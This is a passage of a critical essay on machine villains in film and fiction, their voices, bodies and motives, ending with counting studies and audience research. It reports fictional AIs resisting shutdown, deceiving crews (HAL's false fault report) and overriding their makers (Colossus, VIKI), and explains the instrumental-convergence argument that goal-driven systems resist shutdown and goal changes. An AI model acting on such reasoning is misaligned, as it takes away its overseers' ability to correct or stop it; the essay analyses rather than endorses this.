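Faber finds the same division in stories set on Earth. In 1970s films, computers with male voices tend to be rebellious sons of their programmers or all-knowing fathers, and she connects them with the growing power of armies and corporations. From the 1990s, she finds computers with female voices running homes, often in place of an absent woman. In one of her examples, the Disney television film *Smart House* (1999), a widower's son wins a house whose computer acts as a mother and eventually locks the family in for their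 own safety.

The division is less neat than this suggests. Faber developed her research into a book, *The Computer's Voice* (2020), which describes HAL as authoritarian and the *Enterprise* as warm and passive. Murphy objects in her review, *Liz Faber's The Computer's Voice*, that HAL is soft-spoken and attentive to the crew's state of mind, qualities people more often associate with women. She makes the same point about GERTY, the computer in *Moon* (2009), which has a man's voice and offers to have its memory wiped to protect the hero. HAL is also much more unsettling than it would be if it sounded like a tyrant, because the astronauts trust their lives to a calm voice that would suit a nurse or a doctor.

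Some female villains also have wills of their own. The computer in *Eagle Eye* has a woman's voice and plots to kill the American president. In the video game *Portal* (2007), an artificial intelligence called GLaDOS guides the player through lethal tests with cheerful insincerity. Faber's pattern describes many films and programmes, especially older ones, but the sex of a voice doesn't determine whether a machine is a servant or a threat.

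People seem to expect whichever voice fits the job they have in mind, and those expectations are much older than *2001*. A Smithsonian Magazine writer gives the film too much credit in wondering whether people would now fear disembodied female voices, and whether Apple's assistant Siri would be a man, if HAL had remained Athena. Faber cites a 1924 debate in which the managers of American radio stations, all men, mostly agreed that women made poor announcers. Some said women's voices lacked personality or were monotonous. When Siri came out in 2011, its American voice was female but its British and French voices were male.

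People had the same argument about real machines in the 1980s. Nautilus' *How Talking Machines Got Their Voices* describes a critic named Leveen, who noticed that companies gave synthetic female voices to low-status applications and male voices to higher-status ones. He worried that children would draw conclusions from this about which careers were open to them.

Pause thinks that the threat has changed along with the voices. The computers of the 1960s to 1980s wanted to rule the world around them, while newer ones work their way into people's thoughts and feelings. His main example is Samantha, the operating system in *Her* (2013), who speaks to a lonely man through an earpiece and becomes almost a part of his inner life. The voices have changed, but Samantha is an odd example of a new threat, because she doesn't threaten anybody and does nothing worse than fall in love with hundreds of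 other people and leave.

### A machine that never speaks for itself

Prose fiction doesn't have to give a machine villain a voice, an eye or a plan. The villain in Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) has none of these, and the reader doesn't miss them.

In the story, people live alone underground in small hexagonal rooms. Vashti has buttons for food, music, clothing and a hot bath. She knows several thousand people but almost never sees them in person, and she gives lectures without leaving her chair. Her son Kuno lives on the other side of the world and wants to see her face to face. When she finally visits, he tells her that he has climbed to the surface through an old ventilation shaft. The authorities have threatened to put him out there to die.

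The danger builds through dependence. Everyone who works on the Machine understands a small part of it, and nobody understands the whole. People start to pray to it. Then the music develops a gasping noise, the artificial fruit goes mouldy and the bathwater begins to smell. Vashti complains to a committee, which tells her that the defects will receive attention. Meanwhile, people get used to them. The repair system itself later turns out to need repair.

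The Machine does something like violence only once, when Kuno reaches the surface and long white worms from its repair system come up the shaft, wrap themselves round him and drag him back. The worms make the scene frightening, but they are only equipment, like HAL's pod, and they play no part in the disaster at the end. The Machine stops working, and people who have forgotten how to live without it die in the dark, Vashti and Kuno among them.

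A film could show all this, but it would have trouble keeping the Machine at the centre. Directors would be tempted to give it a voice, which would suggest that it had a mind and had decided to let people die. Forster's Machine makes no decisions, and a voice would partly justify the characters who treat it as a god.

### The Entity

The makers of the *Mission: Impossible* films tried to make a spectacular action villain out of the Entity, a program that runs on the world's networks. In *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), its main weapon is false information. The film opens on a Russian submarine whose instruments show an enemy vessel attacking. The crew fire a torpedo. The enemy, which never existed, then vanishes from their screens, and the torpedo turns round and sinks them.

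After that, nobody can trust anything digital. An intelligence agency fills a room with typists who copy its records onto paper. At an airport, the Entity erases its agent Gabriel from the surveillance video, so the hero, Ethan Hunt, can see him but Hunt's colleagues can't. In Venice, it imitates the voice of Hunt's friend Benji over the radio and sends Hunt the wrong way through the alleys while Gabriel kills someone Hunt loves. The scene is a variation on the acousmêtre, which Chion says can be a speaker whom people mistake for someone else. Hunt mistakes the Entity for a friend he has every reason to believe.

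The Entity also predicts what people will do. Gabriel announces that one of two women will die that night, and he is right. The film can therefore present the program as a kind of fate and Gabriel as its prophet. Gabriel also gives Hunt a physical opponent to chase across the roof of a train.

In *The Final Reckoning* (2025), the Entity takes control of the nuclear powers' missiles one country after another. It shows Hunt a vision of the coming war and demands access to a secure underground data store, where it can survive. Hunt's team use the store as a trap and catch the Entity on a drive that fits in one hand. By the end of its second film, the writers have given the Entity something close to a body so that the heroes can win.

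Some critics found the Entity dull, and the way the films present it helps explain why. It hardly ever speaks as itself, so it can't charm or frighten anyone in conversation as HAL does. Human characters have to explain its abilities and goals, and many reviewers of the second film complained about the amount of explanation in the first hour. Its abilities also vary with the needs of the plot. If it can foresee a murder in Venice, it should also foresee most of Hunt's plans, and the screenwriters have to keep finding reasons why it doesn't. Gabriel could have made up for some of this, but his reasons for serving it remain vague.

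### Is a missing motive frightening?

The British critic Mark Fisher's book *The Weird and the Eerie* (2016) offers a way to defend the use of bodiless villains. Fisher thinks a place or an event is eerie when there is something where there should be nothing, or nothing where there should be something. An abandoned ship is eerie because it should have a crew. Eeriness raises questions about agency, such as whether anyone is behind what is happening and what they could want, and it goes away once we can answer them. One of Fisher's examples is capital, which has no body or substance but has enormous effects on people's lives.

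Fisher died in 2017, before the Entity appeared on screen, but his idea fits it well at first. The submarine crew see an enemy where there is only water, and die without learning who deceived them or why. On this view, giving the villain a face or a grudge would make it less frightening, so critics are wrong to want a more vivid character.

The defence works for the opening of *Dead Reckoning* but not for most of what follows, because a missing motive can frighten people only while it stays missing. Officials soon explain what the Entity is, and by the second film it is making demands of its own. The mystery is gone and the Entity has no personality to replace it, so the audience is left with an abstract villain whose aims are clear.

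Forster's Machine meets Fisher's conditions better than the Entity does. The people in his story have heard its hum since birth and no longer notice it. When the hum stops, the silence alone kills thousands of them, and there is nobody to ask why. Kubrick's film of *2001* also leaves its viewers unsure whether HAL was malfunctioning, protecting the mission or afraid of dying. It reveals at the end that HAL knew more about the mission than the astronauts did, but the clearest account of why HAL killed them is in Clarke's novel.

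## Why the machines turn on people

HAL kills its crew, in Clarke's account, because its orders contradict each other. Other machine villains have other reasons, and five motives cover most of the famous ones:

1. Revolt against servitude. The artificial workers in *R.U.R.* no longer want masters.
2. Hatred. AM, the supercomputer in Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", tortures people because it loathes them.
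3. Self-defence. Skynet starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off.
4. Conflicting orders. HAL has to be honest with the astronauts and also keep a secret from them.
5. Obedience carried too far. The defence computer Colossus prevents war by taking over the world. VIKI, the central computer in the film *I, Robot* (2004), and the robots in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) protect people by taking away their freedom.

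A villain can have more than one of these motives, as HAL does.

### Revolt against servitude

In Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a firm sells artificial workers by the thousand. Its general manager, Domin, says the best worker is the cheapest, so the engineer who designed the robots left out everything that didn't help them work. A robot like the typist Sulla has no reason to revolt. She agrees that she would let the staff cut her to pieces, and says she would then stop moving.

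Helena Glory accidentally gives the robots a reason to turn on people. She comes to the factory to campaign for the robots, marries Domin, and persuades Dr Gall, one of the firm's scientists, to make some of them more human. She hopes this will help them understand people and not hate them. One of the altered robots, Radius, smashes some statues and refuses to work. He tells Helena that he doesn't want a master, and then that he wants to be master over people. When Gall threatens to send him to the stamping mill, where the factory destroys faulty robots, Radius trembles and his heart flutters.

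In their manifesto, the robots call man a parasite and order robots everywhere to kill all of humanity, preserve the factories and go back to work. While the robots surround the house, the people inside argue about whose fault the revolt is. Gall blames his own changes. Busman, who keeps the accounts, points out that Gall altered only a few hundred robots, about one in a million, and blames the number that customers ordered. Governments had also armed the robots and used them as soldiers. Gall's account better explains why the robots want to revolt, especially since Radius leads them, and Busman's better explains why they win.

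Radius later tells the last man alive that anyone who wants to be human has to slaughter and dominate, and advises him to read history. On this view, the robots become dangerous by becoming more like people. Čapek thought critics paid the robots too much attention, and Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* quotes him as saying he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". According to Seton Hill University's *RUR*, the English version of 1923 merged two robot characters into Radius and toned down the ending.

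### Hatred

Ellison's story first appeared in the magazine *IF* in 1967. The Americans, Russians and Chinese each build a computer to run a world war that has become too complicated for people. One of the machines, AM, becomes self-aware, links itself to the others and kills everyone except five people. It keeps them alive underground and has been torturing them for 109 years when the story begins. When one of them tries to climb out, AM blinds him.

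The narrator, Ted, gives two explanations for why AM turned on people, in a passage that LitCharts' *humanity vs technology* quotes. The first is that people gave AM a mind but no way to use it, so it could not "wander" or "belong", and it took revenge on them for trapping it. The second is that all machines have always loathed the soft creatures who built them, but this doesn't explain why they would.

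Ted isn't a reliable witness. He insists that AM has left his mind alone, yet believes the other four are plotting against him. But AM's hatred is not in doubt, because AM describes it at length. It says it contains 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, and that engraving the word "hate" on every tiny part of them wouldn't express a billionth of what it feels.

The neuroscientist Susana Martinez-Conde, in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*, calls AM's motivation the most problematic point in the story. She doubts that conscious thought would lead to action without emotion, and asks where a machine's emotions would come from. Without programmed emotions, a conscious machine might not want to do anything.

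Her objection is a good argument against Ted's idea of an inborn loathing. It is weaker against the idea of a machine that kills, because AM was already fighting a war before it woke up, and a machine can continue a task without feeling anything about it. Ellison needs hatred to explain the torture, which has no military purpose, but not the extermination.

### Self-defence against shutdown

Skynet's motive changes from film to film. In *The Terminator*, Kyle Reese says only that the defence computer became intelligent, saw all people as a threat and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them, though nobody had attacked it. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet acts in self-defence. When its operators try to switch it off, it fires America's nuclear missiles at Russia because it knows that Russia's counterattack will kill its enemies in America.

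Skynet is right that its operators want to switch it off. But three billion people die in the war, and almost none of them had any part in that decision. Killing them all makes sense as self-defence only if Skynet assumes that any human might one day try to switch it off. The film never explains why Skynet wants to go on existing. Its director, James Cameron, treats the wish to live as something that comes with self-awareness.

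In *Terminator 3*, made by a different director, Skynet isn't defending itself. It spreads a computer virus, and the military gives it control of the network, hoping it will remove the virus.

### Conflicting orders

In Clarke's novel *2001*, HAL has orders to report information accurately and to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. This contradiction causes its breakdown, and Clarke compares the computer to a neurotic who can't see his own symptoms. Its first serious act is to report a false fault in the ship's antenna, which cuts off mission control just as controllers are ordering the astronauts to disconnect HAL. HAL has never slept, so it doesn't know that it could wake up again. It thinks of disconnection as death, so the threat of being shut down leads it to kill.

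In Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), later filmed as *2010*, HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, restarts the computer and works out what went wrong. HAL had been designed to be truthful, and the orders to conceal the mission's purpose had made it paranoid. In the film, Chandra says that people who find it easy to lie had told HAL to lie, and that HAL didn't know how.

The film's ending is a kind of test of Chandra's diagnosis. The crew need HAL to fire the ship's engines so they can escape in another vessel, but HAL will be destroyed. They lie to HAL at first, but when Chandra finally tells it the truth, HAL thanks him and fires the engines. If HAL had killed the first crew simply because it wanted to survive, it should have refused. However, the film is a sequel by another director, so it can't settle what Kubrick meant.

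### Obedience carried too far

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the American government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles so that no frightened or angry person can start a war. Colossus discovers Guardian, its Soviet counterpart, and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles, and one destroys a Soviet town before the governments restore the link. Colossus later catches people secretly disarming its missiles and sets off two warheads in their silos as punishment. It then tells the world that its makers built it to prevent war and that it has succeeded.

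Colossus disobeys almost every order that people give it in the film, but it still pursues their original purpose. They also wanted to stay in charge, but they never made that part of its goal.

The robots in Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), called humanoids, follow the directive "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm". They do all the work and stop any hobby or habit that might hurt someone. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a review of a volume that also contains Williamson's later novel, describes a life in which anything dangerous, exciting or new is forbidden. The humanoids operate on the brains of people who can't accept this. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* points out that the surgery removes even the memory of rebelling.

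The inventor of the humanoids, an old man named Sledge, tries to destroy the central machine that controls them from another planet. He fails, and they operate on him. He wakes up cheerful and believes that he only imagined inventing them. His landlord, Underhill, is afraid the humanoids will do the same to him, so he assures them that he is perfectly happy.

Williamson wrote the story soon after the atomic bombings of Japan. In a remark that azurecurve's *The Humanoid Touch* quotes, he said he was worried that inventions made "with the best intentions" might prove disastrous in the long run. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, uses the story to illustrate how science fiction writers comment on one another's work. Asimov's robot stories are an obvious target. His Three Laws of Robotics run as follows:

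1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.
2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless that conflicts with either of the other laws.

Troynovant argues that Asimov and Williamson start from the same basic rules. The First Law's ban on inaction shows how close they are. A robot that must prevent all harm, even against orders, has good reason to take away a man's cigarettes or his car. Asimov's robots mostly don't go this far, but the law's wording doesn't rule it out.

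VIKI, in *I, Robot*, goes further than the humanoids. She decides that people are endangering themselves with war and pollution, so she has household robots keep them indoors by force and accepts that some will die. She gets around the First Law by putting humanity's safety above each person's. The humanoids never have to reinterpret their directive, so Williamson's story is the better warning about instructions. Rewriting VIKI's laws more carefully might not help, because she has already reasoned her way around one clear prohibition.

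### Three cases compared

The table sets HAL beside two computers that control nuclear weapons. The entries for Skynet follow *Terminator 2*.

| | HAL | Colossus | Skynet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal given | Run the ship, report accurately and keep the mission's purpose secret | Prevent war | Run America's strategic defences |
| What triggers the turn | The astronauts plan to disconnect it | The governments cut its link with Guardian | Its operators try to switch it off |
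| Means | A maintenance pod, life support and locked doors | Nuclear missiles, threats and surveillance | Nuclear missiles, then robot soldiers |
| Who is harmed | Four of the five astronauts | A Soviet town, the people near two silos and several of its makers | Three billion people, then the survivors |
| How it ends | Bowman disconnects it | It rules the world, and its designer vows never to accept it | The heroes destroy the research that would lead to it |

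In all three stories, people try to take back control and the machine responds by killing. Bowman and Poole act because they think HAL is making mistakes, while Skynet's operators panic because it is learning too fast. Colossus has been working exactly as its designer intended, but the politicians cut its link to the other machine because they fear what the two might tell each other.

### Are villains with bodies more malicious?

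A common claim is that machine villains with bodies are malicious and harm people because they want to, while those without bodies are coldly logical and indifferent, harming people as a by-product of some other goal. The claim is easy to believe because a robot can strangle someone, whereas a computer usually explains itself in a calm voice.

AM is the clearest counterexample. It has no single body to act through, yet it hates people more than any other villain discussed here. If Ted is right that AM hates people because it can't go anywhere, its lack of a body is part of the reason for its hatred.

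Some villains with bodies are also counterexamples. M3GAN kills people to protect a child. The T-800 is colder than any of the computers. Reese says it feels no pity, remorse or fear, and it kills the wrong Sarah Connors without any sign of enjoyment. Williamson's humanoids mean well throughout, although they are strictly a hybrid antagonist, since one distant machine controls them all.

HAL only seems to support the claim. Its calm voice makes it sound logical, but Clarke describes a machine close to a nervous breakdown.

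A weaker pattern still holds, based on the machines' original roles. Disembodied and hybrid villains usually begin with an important job, such as running a spaceship or a country's missiles, which gives them power over many people at once. Embodied villains more often begin as someone's property. Čapek's robots are workers for sale, Ava is a prisoner and M3GAN is a toy. Their motives tend to concern the people who own them or live with them. AM fits the pattern because its first job was running a war, even though its hatred contradicts the idea of a logical computer.

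A villain's form is therefore a better guide to its position than to its feelings. Even this conclusion is based on about a dozen well-remembered works, and forgotten films might show a different pattern.

### Goals that leave something out

Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, sort AI failures partly by how far people intended them, from accidental through negligent and intentional to malicious. All four labels describe human conduct rather than a machine's feelings. A negligent failure is one that people could have foreseen but didn't. An intentional failure results from a deliberate act that wasn't meant to do harm, which describes Helena's request in *R.U.R.* quite well.

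A wrongly specified goal leaves out something its makers or users care about. Scott and Yampolskiy mention shift-planning software at Starbucks that matched staff to the needs of the business hour by hour and gave workers erratic schedules. The software did its job well, but its goal left out the workers' lives outside the shop. The people who built Colossus made the same kind of mistake with nuclear weapons.

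Conflicting goals also cause harm outside fiction. Scott and Yampolskiy describe a fatal accident in which an Uber car, driving semi-autonomously, dismissed a pedestrian as a false alarm. Reacting to too many false alarms had made the ride jerky. A smooth ride and a safe one are both reasonable goals, but the system balanced them badly. HAL's two orders are harder to reconcile than these goals, but the car failed without anything like HAL's paranoia.

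Scott and Yampolskiy also imagine a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any person, that keeps people in boot camps in perfect physical condition but the worst possible emotional condition. This is close to the world of the humanoids, who would cure the unhappiness with surgery.

### Why almost any goal could lead to resistance

Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to avoid shutdown and gain resources. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argues that, unless its designers take special precautions, it will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would resist shutdown even without a fear of death, because it can't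 win games while it is off.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) and developed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He adds that a machine will have reason to stop people from changing its goal, because a future version with a different goal wouldn't pursue the present one. He also argues that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent machine needn't have wise or kind aims.

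Suppose a system's only goal is to finish a task. It estimates a 90 per cent chance of success if it keeps running and a 20 per cent chance if its operators switch it off and someone else takes over. Preventing the shutdown would therefore raise its estimated chance of success by 70 percentage points. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or counting sand. It changes if resisting would endanger the task, or if the system's goal includes doing what its operators want.

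The argument applies only to systems that plan ahead to achieve a goal, and it doesn't show how strongly any particular system would resist. Omohundro describes these drives as tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them.

### Which plots contain these ideas

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* contains both ideas. Colossus's goal of preventing war leaves out human freedom. It joins forces with Guardian, punishes anyone who interferes and orders a larger computer complex for itself on Crete. Nobody asked it to take these steps, but each one makes war harder to start. The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" fit the theory just as closely. They guard the machine that controls them and operate on people's brains to remove the wish to rebel, because people who could change the directive would be a danger to it.

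In *2001* and its sequel, HAL has conflicting goals and resists being shut down, but he also shows fear and something like mental illness. These traits make him a more moving character, but they also make the argument about AI danger less clear, because a viewer may conclude that a machine without feelings would be safe.

Skynet is only partly an example of instrumental convergence, though it seems an obvious one. In Omohundro's argument, a machine protects itself so that it can achieve some other goal. Skynet's job was to defend the United States, but it saves itself by having the country destroyed. As far as the films show, it wants to survive as an end in itself, as an animal does.

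*The Terminator* and "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" also make the machine turn on people when it becomes self-aware. Neither Omohundro's argument nor Bostrom's depends on self-awareness, and the chess robot could be dangerous without any inner life. Ava's escape in *Ex Machina* fits their reasoning better, because she can't get whatever else she wants if she stays in a locked room and Nathan wipes her memory.

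Ellison's machine acts out of hatred rather than instrumental reasoning. A machine with some other goal might kill everyone in its way, but it would have little reason to spend a century tormenting the last five people.

In most of these stories, the mistake is in a short instruction, such as to prevent war or guard men from harm, which the audience can remember and judge. Developers now train real AI systems on large amounts of data and reward them for good results, so a system can learn the wrong goal without anyone having written it down.

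*R.U.R.* is mainly a story of pride and resentment, but its epilogue comes close to describing a wrongly specified goal. Under their manifesto, the robots were to return to work once every human was dead. A year later they have dug up a billion tons of coal, nine million spindles are running day and night, and they have no more room for what they have made. Alquist, the last human, asks whom it is all for. Radius says they meant it for future generations of robots. But the robots can't manufacture any, because Helena burned the instructions. Their only hope is two robots who have fallen in love, whom Alquist sends off as a new Adam and Eve.

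## How often film machines have bodies and how often they are villains

The machine villains people remember best may not be typical. Researchers have used character lists, plot summaries and subtitles to count how often each kind appears. Their results differ, often because they counted different things.

### How many have bodies

The most useful count of robot bodies in film comes from *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (2021), by Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, robotics researchers in Tehran. They listed 108 different robots from 134 films, counting each robot once even if it returned in sequels. They classed 74 of the 108 (69 per cent) as humanoid.

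Saffari and colleagues call these films some of the best in science fiction, but a score above 5 out of 10 on the film database IMDb was enough to qualify. They also preferred films that are popular now. About a third date from the five years before the count and fewer than 6 per cent from before 1980. That leaves little room for the giant computers of the 1970s, and Colossus, for one, is missing. A few entries come from television series, such as *Humans* and *Black Mirror*.

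Saffari and colleagues define a fictional robot as any artificial entity that can sense and act through technology, real or imagined, and has a role in a film. Their count therefore includes HAL, which can read lips and turn off life support, as well as VIKI from *I, Robot*, Proteus from *Demon Seed* and Samantha from *Her*. They class AIs without a single physical body separately from humanoids and from machines shaped like animals or objects.

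At most 34 of the 108 can therefore be disembodied. The true number must be smaller, because the 34 must also include machines with bodies, such as R2-D2, the barrel-shaped robot in *Star Wars*. About a dozen names on the list clearly belong to computers or programs with no single body, so the share of disembodied characters is between a tenth and a third, and probably nearer a tenth.

The list has some odd entries and omissions. It includes Spider-Man's enemy Dr Octavius and Iron Man, who are both men with machinery attached. For *Avengers: Age of Ultron* it has F.R.I.D.A.Y., Iron Man's helpful computer assistant, but not Ultron. For *The Matrix* it has the flying Sentinels but not Agent Smith. These choices have little effect on the share of humanoids, but they would matter a good deal in a count of villains.

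The Sci-fi Interfaces survey of 327 screen characters, which runs from *Metropolis* to *Upgrade* (2018), also includes many AIs that pass for human. Its class of disembodied characters is small. Only one has a male voice, Iron Man's earlier assistant JARVIS, and about eight have female voices. The blog puts HAL and the computer that runs the city in *Logan's Run* (1976) in a separate "architectural" class, so combining the two classes would raise the count of disembodied characters.

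### Four types of fictional AI

*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) covers 115 AIs that first appeared between 1912 and 2019, including 93 from novels and only seven from films. Nearly all are Japanese or American. Osawa and colleagues chose them with help from six critics and a writer from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, looking for a spread of dates and media, works with social impact, and AIs with unusual features.

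Two experts scored the AIs' traits on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, and their scores agreed closely. The main analysis used nine traits: friendliness to people, general ability, consciousness, acting in a crowd, connection to a network, language, learning, physical presence and human shape. An AI shaped like an animal, for instance, scored 0.25 for human shape.

Osawa and colleagues then used Ward's method to group AIs with similar scores. The method starts with each AI in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the differences within groups. The researchers settled on four groups and named them. The table gives the groups' average scores on the measures related to bodies and villains.

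| Type | Number of AIs | Human shape | Physical presence | Network connection | Friendliness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.84 | Astro Boy |
| Buddy | 26 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.56 | HAL |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.82 | Skynet |
| Machine | 18 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.58 | The Robot Mother in Maurice Hugi's "The Mechanical Mice" |

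The four types are a sensible way to sort machines by what they do for people, but they can't show how many fictional AIs lack a body, because systems without a single body don't have their own group. The Infrastructure group contains Skynet and other networked systems that run facilities, but also Lacia, from Satoshi Hase's novel *Beatless*, who has a humanoid body. HAL is a Buddy, a machine that works beside people and usually has the shape of a tool or vehicle. That group also includes a combat aircraft and a semi-automatic racing car.

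None of the Infrastructure AIs dates from before 1970, and Osawa and colleagues connect the type with the growth of computers and telecommunications. However, Forster's Machine (1909) and Ellison's AM (1967) would both fit the description, so the late start may only reflect the works the critics chose.

Surprisingly, networked systems scored almost as high on friendliness as human-shaped AIs, so the scores don't suggest that writers find them especially sinister. HAL's group scored lower, but the differences between the types weren't statistically significant. Skynet's group also includes a few mass murderers, which its average score doesn't show. And the researchers used friendliness as one of the traits to form the groups, so even a clear difference would have been partly a product of the method.

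### How many are villains

The largest count of AI villains is Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, a data newsletter article that hasn't been peer reviewed. It used a model trained to identify, from more than 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries, whether each film had an AI character and whether that character was a friend or foe of humanity. By this count, AI appears in nearly 15 per cent of this decade's mainstream films, after increases in the 1980s and from the 2010s. It is a villain about half the time, a share that has barely changed in seventy years. These figures imply that around 7 per cent of recent mainstream films have an AI villain.

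The article gives no figure for how often the model classified a film correctly. Some films would be hard for anyone to classify this way. The article notes that in *Terminator 2*, one AI is a hero and another is trying to kill him.

Sci-fi Interfaces seems to have found a smaller share of villains. It rated its characters on a scale from very good to very evil, and roughly a third were good, a third neutral and a third evil, with slightly more evil than good. Without the neutral characters, slightly more than half are evil, which is close to the newsletter's figure. Much of the apparent disagreement may come from the blog's use of a neutral category.

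The blog's author calls these ratings "wholly subjective". One of the rules could also distort any comparison between villains with and without bodies, because a character who has to obey someone else can be rated no worse than somewhat evil. Skynet counts as very evil, but the T-800 in the first *Terminator* film takes orders from Skynet, so a strict reading would make it only somewhat evil, however many people it kills. Robots are more likely than defence computers to have a master, so the rule probably makes villains with bodies seem less evil.

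Saffari and colleagues report a much lower figure, but for a narrower question. Of the 59 robots on their list that work as servants or assistants, 49 are loyal to their owners and ten, or 17 per cent, are not. The figure excludes robots built to fight, and disloyalty isn't the same as villainy, because some owners don't deserve loyalty.

Recchia (2020), a chapter in the book *AI Narratives*, used a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, from the silent era to the present, to trace themes in how films portray and discuss AI. Subtitles are good evidence of what characters talk about, but much weaker evidence of whether a machine has a body. HAL's lines, for example, would read the same if a robot spoke them. The T-800 and the Entity hardly speak, so a search of the dialogue would find them mainly where other characters discuss them.

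### The same films, counted five ways

Four films show how much the counting rules matter. The main AI characters in *Star Wars* (1977) are C-3PO and R2-D2, both friendly. *2001* has HAL. *Terminator 2* has a friendly T-800, a hostile T-1000 and Skynet, and *M3GAN* has a murderous doll.

| What the researcher counts | Total | Villains | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every main AI character | 7 | 4 | 57% |
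| Robots only | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Every main AI character, acclaimed classics only | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Robots only, acclaimed classics only | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Films with at least one AI villain | 4 | 3 | 75% |

The share of villains ranges from 25 to 75 per cent depending on what is counted, even though each character is classified the same way every time. Counting only robots leaves out HAL and Skynet, both of them killers. Counting only classics leaves out *M3GAN*, which is popular but does not have the standing of *2001*. Counting films rather than characters gives the highest figure because a single villain makes a film count as hostile, even if it also has a friendly robot.

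A larger sample wouldn't solve this problem, because the same rule would still leave out the same kinds of character. The rules also affect what a study finds about bodies. Two of the four villains here have a body of their own, but a researcher who counted only robots would find that every villain has one.

### Counting bodies and villains together

None of these studies reports how many villains and non-villains there are among characters with bodies and among those without, which is needed to compare embodied and disembodied villains. Saffari and colleagues recorded each robot's appearance and whether it behaved well or badly, but they broke down both by the robots' jobs and did not report how behavior varied with appearance.

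Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) came closest, in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*. They searched IMDb for films about robots and artificial intelligence and collected 565 pages of plot synopses for the 113 films they found. A program called Alceste divided the text into short passages and sorted them into six classes by which words tended to occur together. The researchers then read the results and named each class.

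"Antagonist" is the largest class, with 27 per cent of the sorted passages. Its typical words include "gun", "shoot", "door" and "truck", and it draws heavily on the *Terminator* films. "Institution" is the smallest, with 8 per cent. Its typical words include "computer", "president" and "Soviet", and *Colossus* and *2001* belong to this class. Peiro and colleagues also arranged the classes on a map with two axes, one running from individuals to systems and the other from good to bad prospects for humanity. Both classes are on the bad side of the map, with "antagonist" towards individuals and "institution" towards systems.

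The percentages are shares of text, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more than one with a short synopsis. They therefore don't show that villains with bodies are about three times as common as those without. The classes also depend on vocabulary. *RoboCop* (1987) is one of the main films in the "antagonist" class, presumably because its synopsis is full of gunfights, although RoboCop is the hero. The *Terminator* films are placed among the individuals because of their chases, although Skynet sent most of the robots doing the chasing. *The Matrix*, in which a system enslaves nearly everyone, falls mostly into another class, called "rule".

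The blog's survey could provide a better answer, because its public spreadsheet has a column for embodiment and another for goodness. Sci-fi Interfaces (2019) has so far used it to compare each trait with gender. For example, about 7 per cent of the characters are very good and 10 per cent are biologically female, in the blog's terms. If the two traits were unrelated, 0.7 per cent of the 327 characters, or between two and three, would be both. The actual number is two, so there is no sign of a link. The same calculation would work for embodiment and villainy, once someone decided how to count a hybrid such as Skynet.

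Without that calculation, only rough estimates are possible. Most AI characters on screen have a humanlike body, and between a third and a half of all AI characters are villains. If characters with and without bodies were equally likely to be villains, embodied villains would outnumber disembodied ones by at least two to one, as humanoids outnumber other AI characters on Saffari and colleagues' list.

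That assumption could easily be wrong. Friendly robots such as R2-D2 and WALL·E increase the number of characters with bodies but not the number of villains, while a computer that controls missiles or a spaceship is well placed to become a villain. In Saffari and colleagues' list, at least five of the dozen or so characters without a single body are villains: HAL, Proteus, VIKI, the computer in *Eagle Eye* and the Red Queen, which kills the staff of an underground laboratory in *Resident Evil* (2002). That is close to the rate for AI characters in general, but a dozen characters are too few to show whether the assumption is right.

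## How people use film villains when they think about AI

Counting villains shows what films contain, but not what viewers come to believe. Someone can watch a film about a killer robot without changing their opinion of robots. Researchers have proposed several ways a story could affect beliefs about the real world. These lead to different predictions, which can be compared with what people say about AI.

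### Vivid examples

The simplest way film villains could affect beliefs about AI is through availability. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in the 1970s. Flying seems more dangerous after a plane crash has been on the news. A film could similarly make a robot attack seem more likely than a computer wrongly rejecting a loan application, because the T-800 is much easier to picture. *Learning From Fiction* (2009), an article on nanotechnology and biotechnology, suggests that fiction can affect which developments people think most likely.

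### Absorption in a story

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, studied what happens when readers become absorbed in a story, concentrating on the events, picturing them and feeling strongly about them. They think this could change beliefs because absorbed readers argue with the story less, feel more as if they have lived through the events, and take the characters' views more seriously because they care about them. In *The Terminator*, for example, the audience learns from Kyle Reese, who is risking his life to save someone from the machine, that nobody can reason with it.

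Green and Brock ran four experiments with 69 to 274 participants each. In the first three, people read a true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed in the story held more beliefs that fitted it and noticed fewer false notes in it. This could be because people who already agreed with the story found it more absorbing. So in the fourth experiment, which used a different story, they gave some readers instructions that made them less absorbed. Those readers' beliefs fitted the story less well.

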